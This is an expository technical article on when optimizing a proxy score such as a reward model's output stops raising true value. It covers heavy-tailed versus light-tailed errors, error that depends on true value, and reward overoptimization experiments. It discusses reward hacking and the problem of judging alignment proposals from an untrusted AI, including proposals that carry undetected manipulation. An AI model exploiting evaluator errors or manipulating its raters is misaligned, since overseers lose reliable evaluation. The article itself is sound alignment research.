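The correlation becomes negative because items with lower true value need larger errors to pass the cutoff, and power-law errors overshoot a higher minimum by more on average. With a tail exponent of 2.5, errors that exceed x average 1.67x. At a cutoff of 2, an item with a true value of 1 needs an error of at least 1, and if it passes, its score averages 2.67. An item with a true value of 0 needs an error of at least 2, and if it passes, its score averages 3.33.

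El-Mhamdi and Hoang take a negative correlation as a sign that further optimization harms the goal. In this example, however, average true value keeps improving until only a tenth of the items remain, even though the correlation reaches zero when about a quarter remain. A negative correlation means the order of the remaining items is misleading, but a tighter cutoff may still be worthwhile. At the other extreme, almost the entire gain is lost while the correlation is near zero.

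### How selective is it safe to be?

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb from their analysis of this case. Let ε be the standard deviation of the error divided by that of true value. In the power-law case, trouble starts when the fraction kept is roughly the size of ε. If ρ is the correlation between score and true value in the whole population, then ε = √(1/ρ² − 1), and the rule is to keep at least that fraction.

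| Correlation in the whole population | Smallest fraction to keep |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 49% (the formula gives 48.4%) |
| 0.99 | 14% |
| 0.99995 | 1% |

These figures are striking because few proxies in practice have a correlation of even 0.9 with what people care about. But the rule leaves out constant factors and comes from an analysis of very small ε, much smaller than 0.48. In the example above, where the correlation is 0.9, the rule's cutoff at the top 48% gives an average true value of 0.75. The top 10% gives 0.90, and even the top 1% gives slightly more than 0.75. So the rule is very cautious for this distribution.

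The conclusion should be more cautious still if true value also has a power-law tail, because there are then exceptional items to select. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's plotted example, value has a tail exponent of 6 and error has one of 2.5. The decline begins only when the cutoff is so strict that about 1 item in 4 million passes. Until then the proxy is useful, even though its error has a much heavier tail than true value.

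El-Mhamdi and Hoang themselves ask whether the stopping rule is robust. They also point out that people who need the rule usually can't observe true value, so they can't measure the correlation.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, summarized both groups' results for independent errors and added a name for the normal case. They call Goodhart's law benign if the correlation among selected items vanishes but expected true value still rises towards its maximum. Their summary table applies this label to every pair of light tails, but it isn't true of exponential errors.

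### The lognormal puzzle

El-Mhamdi and Hoang could not analyze the case of a uniform value with a lognormal error, so they computed it numerically. The results suggested a "double descent", in which expected true value rises, falls, and then rises again above its first peak. They doubted this finding because the very small probabilities involved made the computations noisy. With smaller errors, the rise slowed but did not reverse.

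Thomas and Kwa's theorem implies that expected true value must return to 0.5 as the cutoff rises, because a lognormal error is subexponential and a value that cannot exceed 1 has no tail beyond that point. For a lognormal error with median 1 and standard deviation 0.25, one of the cases they plotted, an accurate calculation gives a single peak of about 0.85 at a cutoff between 3 and 4. Expected true value then falls to about 0.78 at a cutoff of 10 and 0.57 at 100.

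Rounding probably explains the second rise. El-Mhamdi and Hoang computed each small probability by subtracting a number close to one half from one half. Ordinary computer arithmetic returns zero for such a difference when the true answer is below about 1 in 10^16. Items with low true values need the largest errors, so their probabilities are the first to become zero. The computed average then moves towards 1, even though the real average is falling.

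### Rating AI-written alignment proposals

Thomas and Kwa were thinking of people who want research on AI alignment from an AI system they don't fully trust. Alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. A simple model of this use is drawing random 10,000-bit documents until one gets a high rating from a human judge. True value is the quality of the proposal in the document, the proxy score is the rating, and the error is the judge's mistake.

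The plan works only if judging proposals is much easier than writing good ones. According to the post, this is a central point on which the alignment researcher John Wentworth disagrees with Paul Christiano and Jan Leike. The theorems restate part of the disagreement as a question about tails. If the quality of proposals is light-tailed, the judge's errors must not be heavy-tailed, or very strong selection will produce a proposal no better than a random one. If quality is heavy-tailed, the errors must not have a much heavier tail. Since nobody knows which applies, Thomas and Kwa recommend aiming for light-tailed errors. To the extent that the model is accurate, they write, much of alignment reduces to finding a judge that has light-tailed errors, can evaluate very complicated plans, and is not itself dangerous.

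Combining several ratings can lighten the tail, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest for proxies in general. They warn that a plain average keeps the heaviest tail among the ratings it combines. Suppose three judges make independent errors, each exceeding a large x with probability 1/x². One judge's error exceeds 100 with probability 1 in 10,000. The average error exceeds 100 with probability roughly 1 in 30,000, because a single error above 300 is enough. The median exceeds 100 only if at least two judges make errors that large, which happens about 1 time in 33 million. But the median offers no such protection if all three judges fall for the same persuasive but flawed argument.

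This advice assumes that the judge's error is independent of the proposal's quality and that optimization is simply selection above a cutoff. Thomas and Kwa caution that both assumptions are very strong and fail in real life. A reply to the post adds that a trained system may learn an approximation of the rating and optimize that instead, which would add further error. Thomas and Kwa conclude that anyone who relies on human ratings should have a reason to expect light-tailed errors, a reason why training differs importantly from applying a cutoff, or an account of how dependence between error and quality helps.

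Kwa and colleagues prove separate theorems for a setup they consider more realistic for language models, in which training maximizes the proxy score minus a penalty for moving away from the original model (a KL penalty). *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-N avoids the severe failures possible with a KL penalty for a broad class of heavy-tailed scores that excludes power laws. For this class, best-of-N can raise the proxy score no faster than a power of log N.

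## Are the errors of real reward models heavy-tailed?

The theorems on optimized proxies predict opposite outcomes for light-tailed and heavy-tailed errors, so it matters which kind real reward models make. Measurements from 2024 suggested light tails, which made it hard to explain a 2022 experiment in which true value fell under strong optimization.

### True value rises, then falls

Comparing a reward model with human judgment takes many human labels. To avoid collecting them, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labelers. They treated its score, which they call the gold reward, as the true value. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of those labels. The scores from these smaller models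 were the proxy scores.

They then optimized against each proxy, either by reinforcement learning or by best-of-N selection with N up to 60,000. To express the strength of optimization, they used the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from that of the original model. For best-of-N it equals ln N − (N − 1)/N, or about 10 when N is 60,000. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the average gold reward under best-of-N closely followed

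gold reward = αd − βd²,

where α and β are positive constants that depend on the proxy. This curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from data with N up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000. Larger proxies had smaller values of β. Reinforcement learning also made the gold reward rise and then fall, along a slightly different curve.

One of their test questions asks what is full of holes but still holds water. Among 10 answers, a small proxy gave its highest score, 0.23, to a sponge. Among 100, it gave its highest score, 0.90, to a tornado, but the gold reward fell from 0.48 to −0.34. Results from a single question are noisy, though. The top-scoring answer among 30,000, a pothole, had a higher gold reward than the sponge.

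The paper's appendix proves an identity for independent value and error. If both are normal, it is Kelley's formula. The same formula holds approximately if value is normal and the error, whatever its shape, always stays within a small distance of its mean. For such a small error with mean zero, the expected true value at a score of t is about

t − σ_X² × s(t),

where s(t) = −f_V′(t)/f_V(t) is value's log-density slope, which is positive where the density is falling. For a normal value, s(t) = t/σ_V², and the result is close to Rt when the error's variance is small.

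This approximation applies to a fixed score as the error shrinks. At very high scores, a bounded error accounts for less of the score than the formula implies. For example, if value is standard normal and error is uniform between −1 and 1, then R is 0.75, and the formula gives a true value of 7.5 for a score of 10. The true value is actually at least 9, because the error can't exceed 1.

In both cases expected true value rises with the score, so the observed fall needed another explanation. Gao and colleagues wrote that either the noise violated the assumptions of the identity or something other than independent noise was involved. They expected the main cause to be that optimization produces answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in training, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping.

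### Reading a tail from a sample

Kwa and colleagues measured the score distributions of two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B. They gave each model 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). They also gave Starling 16,000 shorter sequences written by Llama 2 7B-chat.

A normal probability plot shows the sorted scores against the values expected from a sorted normal sample of the same size. Normal scores form a straight line, and a heavier upper tail makes the highest points curve upwards. An exponential probability plot compares the upper half of the scores with an exponential distribution in the same way. Its curve bends downwards if the tail is lighter than exponential and keeps getting steeper if the tail is heavy.

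The Hill estimator is meant for power laws. It takes the k highest values, z₁ to z_k, and averages the logarithms of their ratios to the next highest:

H = (1/k) × [ln(z₁/z_(k+1)) + … + ln(z_k/z_(k+1))].

If P(Z > z) falls as 1/z^a, each of these logarithms averages 1/a, so H estimates 1/a. A single estimate can mislead, because H is positive for any sample of distinct positive values, including a normal one. One has to vary k and see whether H settles down. In large samples it takes these values:

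| Values used | Power law with exponent 5 | Standard normal |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| Top 1% | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.08 |

The Pythia model's scores were approximately normal, as were Starling's scores for text written by Llama. For the Llama text, the exponential plot bent downwards and the Hill estimate did not stabilize.

Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous. Their upper tail was heavier than normal, and the exponential plot, which had one outlier, fitted either a light or a heavy tail. The Hill estimate was about 0.20 over part of its range and fluctuated elsewhere. Kwa and colleagues considered this consistent with a light tail, and gave more weight to the Llama-written text because it is closer to what a model in training would produce. They also searched directly for high-scoring token sequences, and found none that scored high enough to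 suggest a heavy tail. Overall, they concluded that the scores are light-tailed.

If the ambiguous tail were a power law, a Hill estimate of 0.20 would mean a tail exponent of 5. In the same paper's best-of-N simulations, errors with that exponent were heavy-tailed enough to eventually make a normally distributed true value decline.

### Why did true value fall?

The theorems imply that optimization should keep working if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. Kwa and colleagues think it stopped working mainly because error and true value depend on each other, since answers with a large error may have features that people dislike. In a footnote, they add that heavy tails may have gone undetected. A better search might find them in the open models, or OpenAI's reward models might have heavy-tailed errors even though the open ones don't.

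One piece of evidence against a difference between OpenAI's reward models and open ones comes from Gao and colleagues' results. Under strong optimization, the average proxy score grew roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, which is about how the best of N normal scores grows. With an exponential tail, the best score would grow in proportion to the KL divergence itself, and with a power law it would grow exponentially. So OpenAI's proxy scores also seem to have had light tails, at least down to events with a probability of about 1 in 60,000.

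The other evidence is that true value also falls with open reward models. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) tested best-of-N with four of them and report that accuracy regularly declined at large N while the proxy score kept rising. One of the four was an OpenAssistant model built on Pythia 1.4B, apparently the one whose scores Kwa and colleagues had found to be nearly normally distributed.

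The puzzle also depends on an assumption slightly stronger than light tails. Efron's theorem guarantees that expected true value never falls as the proxy score rises if the independent error is log-concave, but some light-tailed errors are not log-concave. For example, suppose true value is standard normal and the error is independent of it. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 in 99% of cases and 3 in the other 1%, perhaps because the reward model scores an occasional answer much less accurately. The tail of this error eventually falls as fast as a normal one, but the error is not log-concave.

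| Score | 2 | 3.3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 10 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected true value | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 2.3 |

Only about 1 item in 3,500 scores above 6. Expected true value eventually grows without limit, as the theorem implies, but it regains its earlier peak only at a score of 23, which is too rare ever to be observed. An experiment would therefore show true value rising and then falling without recovering, even though the error is neither heavy-tailed nor dependent on true value. The scores would look heavier than normal on a probability plot, as Starling's did for random tokens. This explanation fits the Pythia model less well, because its scores were close to normal.

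### From the score's tail to the error's

Kwa and colleagues observed scores, not errors. They call a light-tailed score a strong indication that the error is light-tailed too. If value and error are independent, this follows. Choose c so that true value exceeds −c at least half the time. Whenever that happens and the error exceeds t + c, the score exceeds t, so

P(U > t) ≥ ½ × P(X > t + c).

The error's upper tail therefore cannot be heavier than the score's.

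If true value and error are not independent, scores may not reveal large errors. For example, an answer with a true value of −50 and an error of +50 has a score of 0. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that value and error could both be heavy-tailed while their sum is light-tailed, but consider this unusual. However, they also use dependence to explain the fall in true value, and the more we rely on that explanation, the less we can infer about errors from scores. Answers whose large errors are offset by low true value do limited harm under best-of-N, because selection does not favor their ordinary scores.

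Strictly speaking, no reward model has heavy-tailed scores. A reward model accepts a limited number of tokens, so it has a finite number of possible inputs and a highest possible score. Kwa and colleagues therefore count a distribution as heavy-tailed if it reaches large enough values and a heavy-tailed distribution fits it well over its range.

The sample size also limits which part of that range we can see. If 1 output in 10,000 receives an absurdly high score, there is a 5% chance that a sample of 30,000 contains none of them. So the plots don't rule out such outputs being nearly that common. Best-of-60,000 would have an average of six to choose from, and reinforcement learning can make even rarer outputs common.

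The numbers also depend on the scale of the scores. Gao and colleagues note that adding a constant to all of a reward model's scores doesn't change their meaning. But it does change the Hill estimate. Adding 5 to every value of a standard normal variable lowers the estimate from the top 1% from 0.13 to 0.04. If we replace each normal score u by e^u, the scores become lognormal and therefore heavy-tailed, but best-of-N still picks the same answers. So we can infer something about selection from the tail of a score only if the score is on the same scale as true value and the errors on that scale are close to independent.

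*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) shows how easily such estimates go wrong, using scores from a toxicity classifier instead of a reward model. Zhou estimated a tail index that equals 1/a for a power law with exponent a, and zero for tails like the normal and exponential. For texts from four language models, the index was between 0.9 and 1.2, which would mean an extremely heavy tail. But the scores were probabilities, which cannot exceed 1, and many were close to 1. When Zhou converted each probability p to ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit, the index fell to between −0.18 and 0.

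Small samples were a separate problem. With 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the index by 0.28, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. Zhou calculates that, using the top 5% of scores, reliably detecting a difference of 0.10 between two models requires at least 31,400 prompts, and a difference of 0.05 requires 125,600. An error with a tail exponent of 20 has an index of 0.05, so a sample of 30,000 could easily fail to distinguish it from a light-tailed error, although a heavy tail this mild might never matter in practice.

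Zhou also notes that Kwa and colleagues did not check whether their tail estimates remained stable under a fitted model of the tail.

### Estimating the tail for each prompt

Pooling scores across prompts can hide differences between the prompts. Hsu and colleagues estimate a tail shape for each prompt and use it to decide how strongly to favor the highest scores.

They rescale the scores to lie between 0 and 1 and measure the gap between each score and 1. Their model assumes that the fraction of answers with a gap below u is about u^(1/κ). To estimate κ, they apply the Hill estimator to the reciprocals of the gaps, using roughly the √N highest-scoring answers. If κ is 0.1, only about 1 answer in 1,000 scores above 0.5. If κ is 2, 1 answer in 10 scores above 0.99. They call the tail heavy when κ is large, which means that many answers score just below the maximum. In the usual sense of the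 term, a score that cannot exceed 1 is always light-tailed.

When κ is small, their method chooses an answer with a probability that grows exponentially with its score, a softened form of best-of-N. As κ increases, the method favors high scores less strongly, until the probability grows only linearly. The reasoning is that high-scoring answers are worth pursuing when they are rare, but when they are common, favoring them strongly gains little and increases exposure to the reward model's mistakes.

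The tests of Best-of-Tails used school mathematics, competition mathematics and college multiple-choice questions, all with checkable answers. Three language models with 2 to 7 billion parameters wrote the answers, and N ranged from 1 to 1,024. Ordinary best-of-N typically gained accuracy and then lost some of it as N grew. The linear rule avoided the loss but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails generally avoided the loss and reached higher accuracy than the linear rule. With some combinations of models it beat every alternative, and with others it only matched best-of-N or the linear rule. Estimates of tail shape also varied widely across 500 open-ended prompts, so a single tail shape may describe a whole reward model poorly.

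With 1,024 answers, each estimate of κ rests on about 32 of them and has a standard error of about 18%. Hsu and colleagues warn that the estimates can be noisy with fewer than 50 answers. The estimate also uses only proxy scores, so κ may be large because a prompt is easy and most answers deserve a high score, or because the reward model overrates many bad answers. Hsu and colleagues' results support adjusting caution to the prompt but don't measure the tail of the error.

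### Newer measurements

The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested date from 2023, and Gao and colleagues' models belong to the older GPT-3 family. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, examined a newer model, Skywork-Reward-V2. They took two partial solutions to a competition mathematics problem, had a small language model complete each one 5,000 times, and plotted the reward model's scores. The bulk of the distribution was irregular, but the upper tail was close to normal in both cases. This agrees with the 2024 finding, though the samples are smaller and the data are again scores rather than errors.

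Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated Gao and colleagues' design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They varied the number of training comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000, and recorded the highest gold reward that best-of-N reached for any N up to 8,192. This peak grew roughly as √(ln M), as it would when choosing among independent normal variables using comparisons between them.

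In the same model, the peak would grow as ln M if gold rewards had an exponential tail. For the smallest proxy, that formula fitted almost as well as the square root, explaining 99.0% of the variation compared with 99.2%. For the two larger proxies, statistical tests favored the square root. This is modest evidence that true value, as the gold model defines it, has a nearly normal tail. It concerns only the peak, so it doesn't show how the gold reward behaves under stronger optimization.

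Studies that use a gold model could also measure errors directly. Aouad and colleagues' evaluation has both a proxy score and a gold score for about a million answers (8,192 for each of 128 prompts). Once the two scores are on a common scale, the difference between them is each answer's error, and one could check how heavy the tail of the errors is and whether they depend on true value. But these errors would be relative to another AI model. Gao and colleagues caution that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another, so the gold model may share some of the proxy's mistakes.

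Even a clearly heavy-tailed score would not show whether selection is dangerous, because the tail could come from true value. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) compares the score tails of correct and incorrect answers, and finds that best-of-N can keep improving with a heavy-tailed score if the tail of the correct answers dominates. Determining whether the tail comes from true value or error requires knowing which high-scoring answers are good. The method in *Whether or Where?* relies on answers labelled with this information.

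## When the error depends on the true value

The theorems on optimized proxies assume that the error is independent of the true value. A reply to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* calls this assumption implausible, because people choose a proxy that tracks the true value in ordinary situations, and in other situations it may be unrelated to the true value or even move against it. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but not in a world with far more lifeless copies of people than actual people. Similarly, an expert rating AI-written alignment proposals usually judges a proposal accurately, but could misjudge one that contains manipulation too clever to notice.

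El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a failure of this kind. A recommendation algorithm offers content to a user whose tastes drift towards whatever the user has already seen. The algorithm's true value is the user's satisfaction over 100 rounds, and its proxy score comes from a test that underestimates the drift. El-Mhamdi and Hoang compared 100,000 versions of the algorithm, which differed only in how far they moved their recommendations after each response. Proxy and true value had a correlation of 0.8. The best version had a true value of 56,539, but the version with the highest proxy score had a true value of only 986. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider such a simple example compelling evidence about real systems. But the error is a systematic mistake about users, and the good overall correlation did not show how that mistake would affect the version with the highest proxy score.

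Kwa agrees that independence fails in real life but has defended it as a toy model. In Kwa's account, some features of a plan raise its rating because they make the plan better, while others, such as sophisticated words and an optimistic tone, raise the rating without making the plan better. If these other features are equally common in good and bad plans, the error is roughly independent of the true value.

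### Why independence rules out harm

*Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* proves that when error is independent of true value, selecting items above a cutoff is never worse on average than choosing at random. Among items with the same error, the cutoff discards those with the lowest true values, which cannot lower the group's average. Independence matters because it means every such group starts with an average true value of E[V], so the selected items average at least E[V].

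If the error depends on the true value, items with large errors may have a low average true value, so selecting them can do harm. This can happen even if the score is unbiased, meaning that the error averages zero at every true value. Suppose the true value V has density ½e^(−|v|), which has mean zero. Items with a positive true value have no error, while an item with a negative true value v has an error of plus or minus (v² + |v|), with equal probability. A positive error then turns a true value of −5 into a score of 25.

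An item has a 7 in a trillion chance of scoring at least 25 by having a true value of at least 25. It has about a 1 in 600 chance of reaching that score by having a true value of −5 or lower and a favorable error. The selected items therefore have an average true value of about −6, and this average keeps falling as the cutoff rises. The technical post gives a similar example and notes that the method works for any distribution of true value with a finite mean and no lower limit.

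### Correlated normal terms

The simplest kind of dependence is a correlation between two normal terms. Let V and X be jointly normal with mean zero and covariance c. The best guess of V is then a straight line in the score, with slope Cov(V, U)/Var(U). Since U = V + X, the covariance of V and U is σ_V² + c, and so

E[V | U = t] = t × (σ_V² + c) / (σ_V² + σ_X² + 2c).

When c = 0, this is Kelley's formula. The denominator is the variance of the score, which is positive, so the slope has the same sign as σ_V² + c. Expected true value therefore falls as the score rises when c is below −σ_V². A covariance cannot exceed σ_V σ_X in magnitude, so this can happen only if the error has a larger variance than the true value. For example, if V has variance 1, X has variance 9 and c = −2, the slope is −1/6. At a score of 6, the expected true value is −1 and the expected error is 7.

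The table shows value's average share of the excess for two pairs of variances.

| Covariance | Value has variance 4, error 1 | Value has variance 1, error 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71% | 29% |
| 0 | 80% | 20% |
| −1 | 100% | 0% |
| −1.5 | 125% | −25% |

A positive covariance between true value and error moves each term's share of the score towards one half. A negative covariance increases the share of whichever term has the larger variance, and can push it above 100%, with the other term partly cancelling it.

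Majka and El-Mhamdi prove the same formula for selection above a cutoff, but only when value has the larger variance. They conclude that dependence does not change the nature of Goodhart's law when both tails are light. This holds in that case, where σ_V² + c is always positive. But in the example with slope −1/6, stronger selection lowers the true value without limit, even though both terms are normal.

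In that example, score and true value have a correlation of −0.41 across the whole population, so the proxy fails for ordinary items as well as extreme ones, and people would be unlikely to adopt it. Correlated normal terms therefore can't explain a proxy that works at first and fails later, as reward models do under strong optimization. That pattern requires a dependence between error and true value that matters more at high scores.

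### An error that is largest for the worst items

Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed example. True value is exponential with mean 1. In one version of their model, an item with true value v has an error above x with probability

P(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v(x² − 1)), for x ≥ 1.

The lower the true value, the larger the error tends to be. Averaging over all true values gives P(X > x) = 1/x², an ordinary power law. Among items with an error above x, the density of V is proportional to

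e^(−v) × e^(−v(x² − 1)) = e^(−vx²),

which is an exponential distribution with mean 1/x². Nearly all high scores come from large errors, so the items that score above a high cutoff t have an average true value of about 1/t². At a cutoff of 20, this is 0.0025, compared with 1 without selection. An independent error with the same tail would have left the average slightly above 1. Here selection drives true value towards zero, the lowest it can be.

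If the error has tail exponent a instead of 2, the average true value is about 1/t^a. Majka and El-Mhamdi point out that a lighter tail therefore makes true value fall faster as the cutoff rises, which reverses the usual pattern. But fewer items pass a given cutoff when the tail is lighter, and the fraction that passes is also about 1/t^a. If someone chooses what fraction to keep instead of a cutoff, the average true value in this model doesn't depend on the exponent. The top 1 in 400 items, for example, always have an average true value of about 1/400.

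### When the best items have no error

Kwa asked whether light tails are safe if the error depends on the true value but is unbiased and light-tailed at every true value. A counterexample showed that they are not always safe. In it, true value is standard normal. Items with a true value between −1 and 1 have a normal error with variance 4, and all other items have no error.

Kwa gave the limit of expected true value at high scores as 0. A direct calculation gives 1. For v between −1 and 1, the likelihood given a score of t is proportional to

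exp(−v²/2) × exp(−(t − v)²/8), and therefore to exp(−5v²/8 + tv/4).

As the score t rises, the term tv/4 shifts more of the distribution toward higher true values, so it concentrates near v = 1, the top of the interval. An item outside the interval can reach a high score t only if its true value is t, and a standard normal value that large is much rarer than an error of about t − 1 drawn from a distribution with a standard deviation of 2.

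The table compares the counterexample with an independent normal error of variance 4, for which expected true value is t/5.

| Score | Expected V, counterexample | Expected V, independent error |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7 | 0.91 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 2.00 |
| 20 | 0.77 | 4.00 |
| 40 | 0.89 | 8.00 |

Kwa's warning still holds after the correction. Expected true value falls by two-thirds between scores of 1.7 and 4, and about 2% of items score above 4. Expected true value then recovers, but fewer than one item in a million scores above 10, so nobody would observe much of the recovery. It never exceeds 1, however high the score, whereas with independent errors it has no upper bound.

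The two models differ only in that the counterexample removes the errors of items with very high or very low true values. Kwa concluded that selecting by a proxy with independent light-tailed errors can succeed "for the wrong reasons". When the error has a wider spread than the true value, the best items reach the top because the proxy overrates them as much as it overrates mediocre items.

This complicates Thomas and Kwa's suggestion that very good plans may sometimes be easier to evaluate, as when a computer can check a formal proof. Such a check helps if people reject every plan that lacks a valid proof. If they instead pick the plan with the highest rating, worse plans with larger errors may outrank the good plans, because the good plans are rated accurately.

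### Why spread matters more than value

If we move the noisy interval in Kwa's example to between −2 and −1, the same calculation gives a limit of −1, which is worse than choosing at random. The noisiest items end up at the top whether they are good or bad.

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this result. They assume that true value lies in a bounded range and that the error at true value v is normal with mean zero and standard deviation σ(v), where σ is continuous. If σ is largest at a single true value, expected true value tends to that value as the score rises, and also under best-of-N as N grows.

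Suppose a good item has a true value of 1 and an error standard deviation of 1, while a bad item has a true value of −1 and an error standard deviation of 1.5. To reach a score of 3, the good item needs an error of 2 standard deviations and the bad one needs 2.7. At a score of 5, both need 4. At a score of 10, the good item needs 9 and the bad one needs only 7.3. The bad item always needs an error two points larger, but its standard deviation is also larger, so above a score of 5 it needs fewer standard deviations than the good item.

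In general, the logarithm of the error density at a score of t contains the terms

−t²/(2σ(v)²) + tv/σ(v)².

The first term grows as t² and depends on v only through the spread. The true value appears directly only in the second term, which grows as t. If the spread is the same for all items, the first term cancels and the highest true value is favored, as with independent normal errors. If the spread varies, the first term determines which true value is favored once t is large enough.

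Gui and colleagues tested this in 12 simulations. The true value v was uniform between −1.73 and 1.73. The error was normal, and its spread grew with v in six simulations, in proportion to e^(v/1.73), and shrank with v in the other six, in proportion to e^(−v/1.73). The error's spread therefore differed by a factor of about 7.4 between the worst and best items. In each set of six, the correlation between score and true value ranged from 0.5 to 0.95. For each simulation, they drew 20,000 sets of candidates and applied best-of-N with N up to 512.

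When the best items had the widest errors, true value was highest at N = 512 in all six simulations. When the worst items had the widest errors, it rose and then fell in four of the six:

| Correlation of score and true value | N at which true value peaked |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 |
| 0.6 | 6 |
| 0.7 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 32 |
| 0.9 and 0.95 | No decline detected up to 512 |

The largest fall between the peak and N = 512 was 1.94. No item had a true value above 1.73, so that fall took the result below zero, the average for random selection. With a correlation of 0.8, the score still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, but selecting from more than 32 candidates made the result worse. A 7.4-fold difference in spread is large, though, and a smaller one would delay the decline.

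Error that grows with the magnitude of the true value isn't always harmful. Suppose the score is V(1 + ε), where ε is normal with mean zero, so the spread of the error is proportional to |v|. If true values range from −2 to 1, the spread is largest at −2, and selection eventually picks the worst items. If they range from −2 to 2, the spread is equally large at both ends, and the second term favors the best items. In Gui and colleagues' simulations with symmetric uniform and normal true values, this kind of error produced no decline.

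Some forms of dependence preserve the normal rule. Ambitious plans may be an example, because their value and error both vary more. Suppose a plan's ambition A multiplies both its true value V and its error X, so that V = A × V′ and X = A × X′, where V′ and X′ are independent normal variables with mean zero and A is independent of both. At any fixed level of ambition, both terms are normal and Kelley's formula applies. The reliability R is the same at every level because A scales both standard deviations equally, so expected true value is R times the score even when we don't know A. This holds even if A varies so much that both terms have heavy tails. If ambition widened only the errors, R would fall as ambition rose. The highest scores would then be less trustworthy than ordinary scores, because they would come mostly from ambitious plans.

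### Equal spread, unequal tails

One might hope to detect these problems by checking that the error has the same mean and the same variance at every true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this isn't enough. In their example, true value is never positive, and −V is exponential with mean 1. At every true value the error has mean zero and the same variance, but its upper tail follows a power law with exponent

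3 + 1/(1 − v).

The error's tail exponent is 4 for an item with true value 0, 3.5 at −1 and 3.1 at −9, so worse items have slightly heavier error tails. As the cutoff rises, the selected items come increasingly from the worst part of the population, and their expected true value falls without limit. The technical post included a similar problem as an exercise, which was to find an unbiased example in which the error's variance is bounded.

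The true value falls extremely slowly as the cutoff rises, though. Ignoring constant factors, the likelihood of a true value v above a high cutoff t is proportional to e^v × t^(−1/(1 − v)). The first factor reflects how rare bad items are, and the second how much their heavier-tailed errors raise their chance of passing. The product is largest where 1 − v equals the square root of ln t. If the cutoff is a million times the typical size of an error, the likeliest true value is only about −2.7, and fewer than 1 item in 10^18 would pass. The theorem shows that matching means and variances cannot guarantee safety in the limit, but its example would do little harm at any cutoff people could use.

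Gui and colleagues describe when right or wrong answers dominate the highest scores. The group whose scores have the heavier tail dominates. If the tails have the same shape, the group with the larger spread does. A difference in average score matters only if both shape and spread are the same.

### Right and wrong answers

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, by Yano and colleagues, applies this to questions with checkable answers. True value is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a reward model's scores are normally distributed, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for right answers, and mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w for wrong answers. If the standard deviations differ, the error depends on the true value.

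Best-of-N succeeds when the highest-scoring right answer beats the highest-scoring wrong one. The highest of N normal scores is roughly the mean plus √(2 ln N) standard deviations. If right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the wider spread, the best right answer leads at first and the best wrong answer eventually catches up. Setting the two equal gives

μ_c + σ_c √(2 ln N) = μ_w + σ_w √(2 ln N), and therefore N = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)).

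This turnover point is very sensitive to the difference in spread. The values below are for a gap of 1 between the means and a spread of 1 for right answers.

| Spread of wrong answers | Turnover N |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7 |
| 1.25 | 3,000 |
| 1.2 | 270,000 |
| 1.1 | 5 × 10^21 |

Yano and colleagues describe the formula as a rough scale, not the best value of N. The two can be far apart. With a spread of 1.25 and half of all answers right, a direct calculation shows accuracy rising from 50% to a peak of about 74% near N = 30, then falling to 63% at N = 3,000 and below 50% at about N = 45,000. Someone who stopped at the turnover point would generate about 100 times as many answers as the best N requires, but would still do better than choosing at random.

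In this way, true value can rise and then fall without any heavy tail, a pattern that is hard to explain when errors are independent and light-tailed. Yano and colleagues checked how common the necessary conditions are. They used six reward models to score a dataset with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a mathematics or programming problem and a language model.

They report statistics for three combinations of a benchmark and a language model, each tested with the six reward models, which gives 18 comparisons. Right answers had the higher average score in all 18, and wrong answers had the larger variance in 16. Both exceptions involved the same reward model. In a separate count of individual problems, 71% met both conditions for an eventual decline.

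Yet for the four reward models with full results tabulated, average accuracy kept rising up to N = 8,192. For many problems, accuracy may start to fall only at larger N. The variances may also overstate the danger, because they include low scores, which have no effect on which answer scores highest. On the grade-school mathematics problems, wrong answers' scores were skewed downwards for every reward model, so much of their extra spread came from very low scores. The normal model also often fit poorly. In one set of competition mathematics problems, wrong answers' scores passed a standard test for normality in 45% of cases with one reward model and in only about 5% with another.

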